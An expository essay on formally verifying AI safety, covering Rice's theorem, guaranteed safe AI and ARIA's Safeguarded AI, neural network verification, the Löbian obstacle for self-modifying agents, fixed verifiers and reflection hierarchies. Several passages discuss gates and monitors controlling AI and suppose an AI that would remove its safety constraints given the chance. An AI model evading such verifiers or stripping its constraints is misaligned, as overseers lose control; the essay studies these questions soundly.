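Halting alone does not make safety decidable. A program that reports whether a given even number above 2 is the sum of two primes halts on every input, but nobody knows whether it ever reports "no". Melo and colleagues' argument also needs inputs of a fixed length. With inputs of L bits, a verifier can in principle run the system on all 2<sup>L</sup> of them and check each output. For a prompt of only 125 characters, at eight bits each, that means 2<sup>1,000</sup> runs. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the work to about 2<sup>80</sup> steps, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second about 38 million years. Gating takes far less computation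 because it checks only the outputs that the system produces. They also say that a system whose alignment is decidable may still not be aligned.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that restricting systems to finite, halting machines lets a verifier decide the safety of one fixed system, but not of what it becomes by modifying itself. Like Pérez-Acle, he derives this from Rice's theorem, and he concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing its behaviour. That conclusion is too strong for gated systems. The pump's planner can rewrite itself every night, and the rate will stay between 0 and 10 as long as the planner can't alter the gate. Gumbau Mezquita does discuss such containment and counts it as a sacrifice of generality, exactness or speed. The pump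 does make a sacrifice, because it can never deliver a rate of 11, even to a patient who needs it.

### Provably safe systems and guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose putting gates throughout the world's infrastructure. They would combine proof-carrying code with "provably compliant hardware", which would run a program only if it came with a proof that it met a specification. A machine that makes DNA, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety. Untrusted AI systems could write the programs and the proofs, because the hardware would only have to check the proofs. A proof checker can be a short program, and one for the proof language Metamath is 300 lines of Python.

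Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs in use will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify easily. A network would learn how to do a task, and AI tools would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the method as Python code, and the researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. People already knew how to program addition, however, whereas extracting a chatbot's abilities would mean finding code for tasks that nobody knows how to program.

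They also argue that any system without a safety proof must have a flaw. They base this on Gödel's *completeness* theorem, a separate result from 1929, which shows that a statement can be proved from given axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies those axioms. They infer that, because computers are finite, somebody can violate any safety property that has no proof.

The completeness theorem does not show that a system with no safety proof must have a violation. If PA is consistent, it can't prove Con, so the theorem implies that PA has a model in which Con is false. But that model contains extra "numbers", and no ordinary number codes a proof of 0 = 1. The conclusion does hold for a completely described finite machine, because checking every possible state will either find a violation or amount to a proof that there is none. Such a proof may be too long to write down, so the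 lack of a usable proof does not show that there is a violation for an attacker to find.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper that Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, set out a broader framework. A guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
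- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects; and
- a **verifier**, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

For the pump, the world model would describe how the drug moves through the body, and the specification might limit the drug's concentration in the blood. The verifier would have to show that no series of rates the gate allows can push the concentration above this limit in any body that fits the model. This result would be much more useful than the bound on g(x), but also much harder to prove.

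Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. The scale for world models runs from having no model, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect, to models verified against the laws of physics. The scale for verifiers has eleven levels, from no quantitative guarantee to a proof that a person can read and check. Only the top three levels provide strong guarantees, and the lowest of these requires a bound on how much of the system's possible behaviour the tests have missed.

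### From guaranteed AI to guaranteed software

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt described here to put this framework into practice. Dalrymple initially led the programme. When it began in 2024, it aimed to demonstrate AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

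By 2026 the programme had changed course. ARIA (2025) announced that it was dropping a planned phase of machine-learning research because it expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon anyway. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann, the current programme director, writes that the £18 million meant for that phase went to tools that let AI agents produce verified software and models. She adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

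The new aim is easier to support with evidence. Ammann cites an earlier US military research programme in which verified components, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. People put great effort into writing those proofs, and AI may make such proofs much easier to produce. But proving that a program has no security holes does not show that the AI that wrote it is safe. Ammann writes that as machines do more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to examine.

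### Wrong specifications and incomplete world models

Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the threats people worry about most are not symbolic. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. This proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

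DNA synthesis is an even harder case. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise says that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

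One reader objected that Dickson was attacking a much bigger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make in their nearer-term examples. These include a synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences rather than a simulated body. The objection is fair, but as with the pump, engineers can prove only that the machine never makes anything on the list, not that the list contains everything dangerous. Dickson's criticism does apply to a more ambitious example from Dalrymple and colleagues, in which an AI verifies that the risk from any given sequence is below a bound. His description of their goal as a failure rate of zero is less fair, because their definition allows a bound on the probability of harm.

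Such a bound depends heavily on the world model. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, a system provably meets its specification for n steps according to the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability is 99.9% for one step but only about 37% for a thousand. To guarantee 99% over a thousand steps, ε can be at most about one in a hundred thousand. This is one reason to certify a system for a short period and verify it again before it continues, as they suggest.

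They also recommend monitoring the system while it runs. A self-driving car could check whether the road still fits the assumptions in its world model, and hand over to a simpler backup controller when it doesn't. It needs the backup because switching off the controller of a moving car isn't safe. Because nobody can predict human behaviour in detail, they suggest verifying the system against every behaviour in a broad set. However, a set broad enough to be realistic may include behaviour that makes any useful action unsafe.

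Critics object that the world is too complex to model. Proponents reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a model good enough for one attacker's plan to work may not cover every way of doing harm, as a verifier's model must. Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit world model at least lets other people inspect and challenge those assumptions.

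Specifications raise similar problems even when everything involved is software. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, one programmer agrees that a program can carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions at once. But he asks how anyone would specify that a series of innocent-looking requests from a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The specification would have to cover everything the program might affect. Omohundro answers that the server should be verified too, and concedes that the transition will be dangerous while older, unverified systems remain in use.

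Finally, a proof about a machine is useful only if it describes the machine actually being used. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily rule out a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect, and that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell which program is answering. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when its sensors detect tampering. Ammann's plan still treats the link between a proof and the actual system as an open problem.

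### The size of the networks

Some engineers try to verify the neural network itself. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and two identical neurons that each output x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The network subtracts one neuron's output from the other's, so its output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only ranges calculates that each neuron outputs something between 0 and 1, so it bounds the difference between −1 and 1. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful. If the verifier handles positive and negative x separately, it can track exact formulas and show that the output is 0 in both cases. Each additional neuron that needs splitting can double the number of cases, so k neurons may require 2<sup>k</sup> cases.

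The leading tools combine much better bounds with this kind of splitting. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe neural network verification as an open problem. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, ran on a machine with one graphics processor, and the time limits for all the questions in a benchmark could total at most six hours. The benchmarks include ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each, and the image classifier VGG-16, which has about 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-3, a 2020 language model, has 175 billion, over a thousand times as many.

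Comparing sizes understates the difficulty, because the properties these tools prove are also modest. They typically check whether any change to one particular image, within a small limit for each pixel, can alter the network's classification. The result applies only to that image. Nobody has an equally precise way of stating that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, so a faster verifier still could not prove it.

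Dalrymple and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by letting the verifier check a system's outputs rather than its network. This works well when the output is a pump rate or a program with a clear specification. For medical advice, the checker needs a definition of harm and a model of what the patient will do, so the work saved by not verifying the network goes into developing these instead.

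### How much of this is due to Gödel

Some limits on proving a system safe are independent of Gödel's theorems. Suppose engineers had a device that instantly and correctly answered every question of arithmetic, so that neither incompleteness nor computing time limited them. They could determine whether a given network of any size would ever produce a given output. They still could not use the device to determine whether 10 millilitres an hour would harm a particular patient, whether a list of pathogens was complete, or whether a distant server was running the program they had verified.

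Large networks are hard to verify because the calculations required are so long, not because of incompleteness. For a fixed network, a finite set of inputs and a precise property, a finite calculation settles whether the property holds, and Peano arithmetic can in principle prove the answer.

Incompleteness and Rice's theorem force the designer to reject some safe programs. They also matter when a gate accepts proofs instead of numbers. To conclude that every program the gate admits is safe, the designer must assume that the gate's axioms never prove a false claim of safety. If the axioms are those of PA, this assumption is small compared with the ones she has already made about the patient and the drug. But it is a form of the reflection principle, so a machine that reasons only from those axioms cannot in general prove it.

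## The Löbian obstacle: why an agent cannot prove its equal trustworthy

A machine that cannot prove its own axioms reliable has a problem when it must decide by itself whether to build another machine that uses the same axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a draft paper, which Yudkowsky announced in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013).

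Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft is about agents that build successors. A successor may be a new machine or the same machine after it has rewritten its own code. An agent design is "tiling" if agents of that design approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve further ones, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the most direct way to build a tiling agent from formal logic fails because of Löb's theorem, and they named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

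### Two numbers and a cautious agent

To adapt an example from the draft, suppose a machine has two empty registers, and an agent can write a whole number in each. If the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, the agent's owner gains $20. If the registers stay empty, she gains nothing. Any other pair costs her $1,000. The agent is cautious, so it writes a pair only after proving in PA that the pair is right.

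The agent can easily do this alone. It proves that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, and writes 2 and 6. But suppose it can instead switch on a successor that will do the writing. The successor finds proofs faster but uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. The agent's own rule allows it to switch the successor on only if it can prove that this will not cost its owner $1,000.

Let R(x, y) stand for "x + y = 8 and x × y = 12", and □R(x, y) for "PA proves R(x, y)". The agent would like to reason as follows, for all numbers x and y:

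1. If the successor writes x and y, then □R(x, y). *From the successor's code.*
2. If □R(x, y), then R(x, y). *What PA proves is true.*
3. If the successor writes x and y, then R(x, y). *From lines 1 and 2.*

Line 1 is an ordinary fact about a program, and the agent can prove it by reading the code. Line 3 is what the agent needs. But line 2 is a form of the reflection principle, and the agent needs line 2 for every pair, because it doesn't know which pair the successor will write.

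For the pair 3 and 5, line 2 becomes "if PA proves R(3, 5), then R(3, 5)". By Löb's theorem, PA proves this conditional only if it also proves R(3, 5), which includes the false claim that 3 × 5 = 12. PA also proves that 3 × 5 = 15, so it would then be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove line 2.

The agent can easily prove that 3 and 5 are the wrong numbers. But it cannot prove that the successor will never find a proof that they are the right numbers, so it leaves the successor switched off.

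If the successor printed a proof that 2 and 6 are right, the agent could check it and agree. The difficulty arises only when the agent must approve the successor's conclusions before seeing the proofs.

The same argument applies to other tasks and to any consistent system T that contains PA. Let S(b) mean that action b would have an acceptable outcome. If the successor acts only on proofs in T, the parent must prove □S(b) → S(b) for every action b that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for actions where T already proves S(b). The parent can still approve a successor that chooses from a short list of actions the parent has already proved acceptable, but such a successor adds little.

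An agent that weighed probabilities would find the decision about the registers easier. If it were 99% sure that the successor would write the right pair, with a 1% chance of a wrong pair, switching it on would be worth 0.99 × $20 − 0.01 × $1,000, or $9.80 on average. A 99% chance is not enough for the cautious agent, because its rule requires a proof.

The agent faces this problem even if it builds nothing, because the agent that runs tomorrow is a successor of the one that runs today. The post *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes a series of agents, each of which can continue, quit or explode. Each agent looks for a proof in PA that one of these options is worth at least a certain amount, starting with the largest amounts, and takes the first option for which it finds one. If no later agent explodes, continuing is the right choice, so a sensible series would continue forever. But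 to justify continuing, an agent has to prove something about what all the later agents will do, and they act on proofs in PA.

### Adding the missing premise

One possible repair is to give the agent line 2 as an extra axiom. If the axiom covers only proofs in PA, the agent can approve a successor that uses PA. But the successor's system is then weaker than the agent's, and by the same method the successor can approve only an even weaker system, so the chain of successors eventually ends.

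If the new axioms instead cover proofs in the enlarged system itself, that system proves □φ → φ for every sentence φ, where the box now refers to its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, it then proves every φ, including "3 × 5 = 12". The agent can now approve its equal, but it can also prove that 3 and 5 are the right numbers, so it may write them.

Loosening the rule can also make the agent approve every pair, right or wrong. Suppose the agent counts a pair as approved if the pair is right, or if PA proves that the pair counts as approved. The second condition is meant to pass approval along a chain of agents that all use PA. Let A stand for "3 and 5 count as approved", where 3 and 5 are a wrong pair. A is then equivalent to its own provability, so it amounts to the sentence Henkin asked about. By definition, □A implies A, and PA can prove this, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A. The same reasoning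 works for every other pair.

### Why the parent has to reason in general terms

The parent can easily avoid this problem in the register puzzle by requiring the successor to add and multiply the two numbers before writing them, and to stop if the results are not 8 and 12. PA can prove that a multiplication routine works correctly, so the parent can prove line 3 without using line 2. The successor can find its numbers by any method, just as the planner behind the hospital pump's gate could use any method.

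For many tasks, however, nobody has a test as simple as multiplication, and the parent may not be able to work out what a more capable successor will do. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The parent therefore has to approve the successor based on its general properties. They call this kind of reasoning "Vingean reflection".

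Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, which gave them good reason to believe its moves would tend towards winning.

In a formal proof, the successor's actions therefore appear only in general statements. The parent may prove "for all x and y, if the successor writes x and y, then R(x, y)", but it should not have to prove "the successor will write 2 and 6" first, so line 2 has to hold for every pair, including absurd ones like 3 and 5.

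Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, violates this principle. In that model, an agent chooses by evaluating the consequences of each option. If one option is to build a successor, the consequences depend on what the successor will do, which the agent cannot work out. They therefore review work on agents that use formal proofs. In presenting the paper, MIRI says that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but that proofs seemed to be the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time.

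An action that nobody can predict may still be easy to check, so the Vingean principle establishes less than it may seem to. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its next move, but any chess player could confirm that the move was legal. A parent that stays in place and checks each action as it is proposed does not need to approve them all in advance. The Löbian obstacle matters most when the parent will not be there to check, for instance because the successor has replaced it.

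### Why use proofs at all

Yudkowsky argues for proofs on the grounds that small risks accumulate. Suppose an agent rewrites itself a million times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals. The chance that at least one rewrite corrupts them is about 63%. Testing each new version on sample problems is unlikely to bring the risk per rewrite close to zero. Proofs don't add a new risk of this kind with each rewrite, because the millionth proof is as reliable as the first if the axioms are true and the proof checker works.

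He restricts this argument to certain changes made early in an AI system's development, when rewriting happens within the highly predictable environment of a computer chip. The restriction matters because a proof that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one depends on little besides logic and the chip, while a proof that a new plan will not hurt anyone also depends on a model of the world, which may be wrong in a different way each time.

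The draft does not claim that the Löbian obstacle will prevent anyone from building AI. Yudkowsky describes its content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work" and compares it to a description of a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That description is far from Deep Blue, but in his view someone who couldn't give it would be confused about chess itself and would have no hope of building a player with limited resources. He adds that nobody can be certain the same is true of self-modifying AI.

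In the discussion below his post, one critic objects that the analogy assumes the draft has chosen a relevant model. The critic suggests there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, including the Chinese economy and a chess program that adjusts its own scoring rules. The reply is that research has to start somewhere, and that a precise model at least lets people state exactly what it lacks. In another comment, a defender of the draft concedes that it is "neither obvious nor certain" that work on the problem brings safe AI closer. These comments are a fair defence of studying the obstacle, but they give little reason to expect real systems to encounter it.

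### What would count as a solution

The draft sets out four requirements, which explain why simply getting one agent to approve another would not be enough:

- **Indefinite tiling.** An agent should be able to approve a successor of its own kind, which can do the same, with no last member of the series and no loss of strength along the way.
- **Coherent quantified belief.** What the agent believes about all cases should fit what it believes about each one. It should not accept that every particular number passes a test and also hold that some number fails it.
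- **Reflective trust.** The agent should be able to rely on its own way of reasoning, including conclusions that it has yet to reach.
- **Naturalistic trust.** The agent should treat reasoners, itself included, as ordinary parts of the world, and trust a reliable one wherever it finds it.

An agent can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. An agent that approves every copy it builds, but distrusts an identical machine it did not build, meets the first requirement and fails the last. An agent using PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" violates the second, because it holds that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 while ruling out each particular number. The workarounds in the draft let agents approve equally strong successors, but do not meet all four requirements.

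### Keeping the verifier fixed

The main objection is that an AI system can improve itself without proving that its proofs are reliable. Its designers can keep the verifier fixed and let the system change everything else, provided each change comes with a proof of safety. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student with experience in AI and software verification, made this argument in the discussion of Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 post *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*.

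Steinhardt considers a program that repeatedly chooses an action, updates its picture of the world and calculates how well it is doing. The program is meant to improve itself by replacing the part that chooses actions. Deciding whether an arbitrary replacement would be an improvement is probably impossible, but the program can propose replacements that are easy to analyse. It can divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, and draw an arrow from one group to another whenever some state in the first could lead to some state in the second. A computer can then settle many questions about the replacement by following the arrows.

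For the hospital pump, the groups might be low, medium and high concentrations of the drug in the blood. Suppose a proposed controller delivers the drug only when the concentration is low. In the model, one dose can raise a low concentration to medium at most, and a medium concentration never rises to high without a dose. No arrow then leads from low or medium to high, so a patient who starts at low never reaches high, as long as the model is right. The proof doesn't refer to what the controller can prove.

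Steinhardt accepts that a program can't approve a change just because its future self will act only on proofs of safety. He concludes that researchers should use better methods, many of which already exist in verification, rather than develop a new branch of logic to make a naive method work. He also finds it implausible that the obstacle is fundamental, since people predict their own behaviour fairly well without running into it.

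Benja Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work started from requiring a proof of safety for each change. MIRI's worry came from the reasoning that makes Steinhardt's proposal look safe, not from the possibility, suggested by Rice's theorem, that some safe changes have no proof. The argument is that the first version of the system is safe and accepts a successor only with a proof that the successor is safe, so the successor is safe too. The last step assumes that whatever the verifier proves is true. Fallenstein thinks this reasoning is fine for a designer, but the system cannot use it about itself.

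He argues that the system would need to. Suppose AI 1 builds AI 2, which builds AI 3, and so on up to AI 1,000,000, whose design principles nobody today would understand. The designer cannot examine AI 1,000,000 in detail, so she has to argue that AI 999,999 builds only safe successors, because AI 999,998 built it and also builds only safe successors, and so on back to the start. AI 1 cannot examine AI 1,000,000 either, so it needs the same argument before it can approve AI 2.

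Whether this reply works depends on what the verifier has to prove about each change. Another participant in the discussion imagined an AI system that uses a robot arm to bake cakes inside a box. The box also contains a button that kills a puppy, and a safety module vetoes any plan with more than a negligible chance of pressing it. The participant asked whether the module would really have to refuse if the system proposed replacing one of its sorting routines with a faster one.

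If the module requires a proof that the new version will never press the button, whatever it later turns itself into, it may well have to reject the new version. The new version will accept further changes when it finds proofs that they are safe, so the module would have to prove that such proofs are reliable, and Löb's theorem blocks this. The module could instead require only a proof that the new routine sorts every list exactly as the old one did and that the change leaves the module itself unaltered. Both are ordinary facts about code. The designer can then argue, one change at a time, that the module remains in control of every later version. She still has to trust the module, but this approach doesn't require it to prove its own trustworthiness.

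Fallenstein's argument is therefore a strong objection to a verifier that has to guarantee everything a system's descendants will ever do, but a weak one to a verifier that enforces a fixed restriction at every step. The second kind rules out some improvements. If the module cannot recognise that a new kind of oven is safe, no later version of the system will be able to use it. The restriction may also become outdated. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one commenter proposed an AI system with unchangeable rules for thinking and deciding, and a changeable store of beliefs, but noticed that the system's goal makes sense only in terms of those beliefs. For example, the baking system may learn that a radio signal can trigger the button. A module that only watches for things touching the button will then not be enough to protect the puppy.

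Steinhardt and Fallenstein identified the point on which they disagreed but did not settle it. Fallenstein doubted that ordinary human reasoning could keep an agent's values intact through a billion changes, and knew of no way to reach the necessary confidence except something like formal proof. Steinhardt thought some method closer to human reasoning would probably be safe enough and not subject to Löb's theorem. He also complained that MIRI had no concrete example of the obstacle in a realistic system. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, and pointed out that nobody could yet write down any general AI system, with or without the obstacle.

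A third suggestion in the same discussion was to run each proposed successor in simulation instead of proving anything about it. This avoids Löb's theorem, but each rewrite again carries a small independent risk, which is the problem that led Yudkowsky to proofs.

### Later versions of the fixed verifier

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) shows how a verifier can control a program that changes its own rules. Nada Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard, works with programming languages in which a running program can alter its interpreter, the software that gives the program its meaning. Researchers largely abandoned the most flexible of these languages because proving anything about programs written in them was so hard. Amin proposes that every alteration carry a proof, which a small independent kernel checks before the alteration takes effect. Only the kernel has to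 be trustworthy, so a language model can write both the alteration and the proof.

In her example, the expression (2 3 4) initially has no useful meaning, because 2 is a number and the first position should hold an operation. A program proposes that a number in first position should mean multiplication. The kernel accepts a proof that this adds a new meaning without changing the existing ones, so (2 3 4) now gives 24 and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The kernel rejects another proposal, which would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists for it.

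Each accepted change preserves the original meanings, so any series of accepted changes does too. A restriction of this kind avoids the obstacle because no proof has to show that later proofs can be trusted. Amin also allows changes to the acceptance rules, but only through another gate one level up, which has its own rules. Her example guarantees that old programs keep working, which is much easier to state than the safety of an agent's actions. Her open questions include the logic of repeated reflection and which systems no gate can govern.

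The idea also came up in a comment on *seeking collaborators* (2024), a post by Abram Demski, who at the time knew of nobody else from the earlier work on tiling who was still pursuing it. The commenter suggested studying AI systems with a "fixed meta level", where the learning algorithm stays the same while the system it produces becomes very capable. This might make good behaviour easier to establish than in a system that can rewrite everything. The commenter noted that today's deep learning already fits this description, since developers choose the training procedure and training changes only the network.

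Demski answered that keeping the learning algorithm fixed does not fix what it produces. Nobody knows how to rule out that a trained network contains something like an agent, with its own views about self-improvement. The reader replied that a good enough guarantee about the whole system would also have to cover such a part. That seems right, but it makes the guarantee much harder to obtain. The pump's gate and Amin's kernel are short programs that people can read, and they check everything that passes through them, whereas a fixed training procedure does not check anything the finished network does.

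Demski also thinks that tiling matters even for systems that nobody intends to let modify themselves. If an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers have to work against it to make sure it never gets one. A fixed verifier keeps the constraints in place only as long as the designers succeed, whereas a system with a tiling design would choose to preserve them.

Even so, he has lost interest in the proof-based approach to tiling. He thinks it is a mistake to demand a proof that every action is safe, and would rather prove properties of the whole system. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) therefore considers agents that maximise expected utility rather than agents that must prove their actions will succeed.

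## Trust from a stronger theory

An agent that reasons in PA cannot prove that whatever PA proves is true, but its designer can add that claim as an assumption. Logicians have studied this approach since the 1930s. For a sound theory T, the theory T+1 consists of T plus the reflection statement □φ → φ for every sentence φ, where □ means "T proves". T proves only truths, so every added statement is true and T+1 is also sound. T+1 is stronger than T because one of the added statements implies that T is consistent.

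An agent that uses T+1 can rely on unseen proofs in T, but not on unseen proofs in T+1. Adding reflection for T+1 gives T+2, which lets the agent rely on unseen proofs in T+1 but not on those in T+2.

### Levels beyond the whole numbers

The theory T+ω combines the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on. Any proof uses finitely many axioms, so each theorem of T+ω is a theorem of some T+n. T+ω proves the reflection statements for every T+n but not for itself. Adding the reflection statements for T+ω gives T+ω+1.

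Ordinals are numbers that mark positions in a line that may be infinitely long, and ω (omega) is the first ordinal after all the whole numbers. Next come ω+1, ω+2 and so on, then ω·2, and much later ω<sup>2</sup>, ω<sup>ω</sup> and ε₀, the ordinal used in Gentzen's consistency proof for PA. Anyone who keeps moving to earlier positions must stop after finitely many moves. For example, the first move from ω must land on a whole number, and if that number is a billion, at most a billion moves remain.

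At infinite levels, the axioms of T+α depend on a program that arranges the positions before α. For example, a program can present ω·2 by putting all the even numbers before all the odd ones: 0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, …. Many other programs present the same ordinal.

### What the extra strength can prove

Statements about proofs help with ordinary arithmetic. Reuben Goodstein published an example in 1944. It starts with a number written in powers of 2, so that 4 becomes 2<sup>2</sup>. Any exponent larger than 2 is also written in powers of 2. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, which gives 3<sup>3</sup> − 1 = 26. Written in powers of 3, this is 2·3<sup>2</sup> + 2·3 + 2. The next step changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, which gives 41. Continuing in this way gives 60, then 83. The numbers grow for a very long time, but the sequence eventually reaches 0, after a number of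 steps with over 120 million digits.

The proof replaces the base with ω at each stage. Then 26 becomes ω<sup>2</sup>·2 + ω·2 + 2, 41 becomes ω<sup>2</sup>·2 + ω·2 + 1, and 60 becomes ω<sup>2</sup>·2 + ω·2. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it. The ordinals therefore keep decreasing, so the sequence has to end. The same argument works for every starting number.

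For each particular starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0. PA even proves the general statement "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0". But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove "for every n, the sequence from n reaches 0". The missing step is uniform reflection, which says, for each formula φ(x):

for every x, if PA proves φ(x), then φ(x).

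The statements □φ → φ that define T+1 make up local reflection, which treats each sentence separately. Local reflection is too weak to prove Goodstein's theorem, which says that all Goodstein sequences end. If PA proves φ, then □φ → φ follows from φ. If PA doesn't prove φ, then □φ → φ follows from the true statement "PA does not prove φ", which has the same form as Goldbach's conjecture. So PA plus every true sentence of that form proves all of local reflection, but it still doesn't prove Goodstein's theorem. The same argument applies at every higher level, so no amount of repeated local reflection proves the theorem, although one step of uniform reflection does.

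### Turing's and Feferman's theorems

Alan Turing introduced these sequences of theories in 1939, using local reflection. He proved that for every true sentence of Goldbach's form, some program presents the ordinal ω+1 so that the theory at that level, starting from PA, proves the sentence. So if Goldbach's conjecture is true, some theory at level ω+1 proves it.

A simplified version of Turing's trick shows why this doesn't help number theorists. Let PA\* have the axioms of PA and, if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, the additional axiom 0 = 1. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, there is no such number, and PA\* has the same axioms as PA. PA can prove that a counterexample to the conjecture would make PA\* inconsistent, so if we add "PA\* is consistent" to PA, the conjecture follows. But to know that PA\* is PA, and therefore that we had added only the consistency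 of PA, we would already have to know that the conjecture is true.

Turing put a clause of this kind into the program that presents the ordinal. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, describe how Solomon Feferman used more intricate versions of the same device in 1962. Turing had conjectured that repeated local reflection could eventually prove every arithmetical truth. Feferman refuted this for local reflection but proved it for uniform reflection, and showed that no truth needs a level higher than ω to the power ω<sup>ω+1</sup>, which is below ε₀.

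The new proof by Pakhomov and colleagues makes the catch easy to see. Given any arithmetical sentence φ, it goes as follows:

1. Write a program that puts some whole numbers in an order L, built so that L has no infinite descending sequence exactly when φ is true.
2. Show that PA proves φ if we let it use induction along L.
3. Show that repeating uniform reflection along L, plus one more step, yields induction along L.

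The resulting theory proves φ. But none of these steps assumes that φ is true, so the recipe also produces a "proof" of any false sentence. We could apply it to Goldbach's conjecture and to its negation, and get one theory that proves the conjecture and another that proves its negation. Only one of the two orders would be free of infinite descents, and finding out which one is the same problem as deciding the conjecture.

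No single program can present a level that settles everything, because the theory at that level would still have recognisable axioms and so would be incomplete. Feferman also proved that some infinite paths through the possible presentations reach every arithmetical truth, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that no such path can be defined, even in a language far richer than that of arithmetic.

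A more cautious reasoner could wait to move to a new level until an earlier theory had proved that the order leading there has no infinite descent. Halbach (2026) reports in the lecture slides *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* that if this reasoner starts from PA and uses uniform reflection, it proves the same arithmetical theorems as a known theory of sets of numbers, which is stronger than PA but much weaker than ZF. This method never relies on a disguised guess, but it leaves many truths unproved.

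### A finite chain of successors

Suppose an agent at level α reasons in PA+α, which is built from PA by adding uniform reflection at each step. It can approve a successor at any lower level β, because its axioms include "what PA+β proves is true". In the register puzzle, this gives it line 2 of the argument for all pairs of numbers at once. The successor can then approve another agent at a level below β. An agent at level 3 can therefore start a chain of at most three successors. The last one uses plain PA and cannot approve a successor that also uses PA.

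Starting at an infinite level gives the agents more flexibility. An agent at level ω can put its successor at level one million, and a million more approvals can follow. A chain that starts at level ω·3 allows three such choices. The first agent can pick a successor at ω·2 plus a million, and when the chain has counted down to ω·2, the agent there can pick a new number, as can the agent at ω. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every such chain ends. An endless chain requires theories that are not arranged along ordinals, and some logicians have constructed them.

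The end of the chain may not matter much in practice. Any physical machine rewrites itself only finitely many times, and a designer who expects a million rewrites can start at level one million. Most practical work also doesn't need the proofs that later agents lose. These agents can't prove that certain theories are consistent, or prove statements like Goodstein's theorem, but they can still add, multiply and verify a sorting routine.

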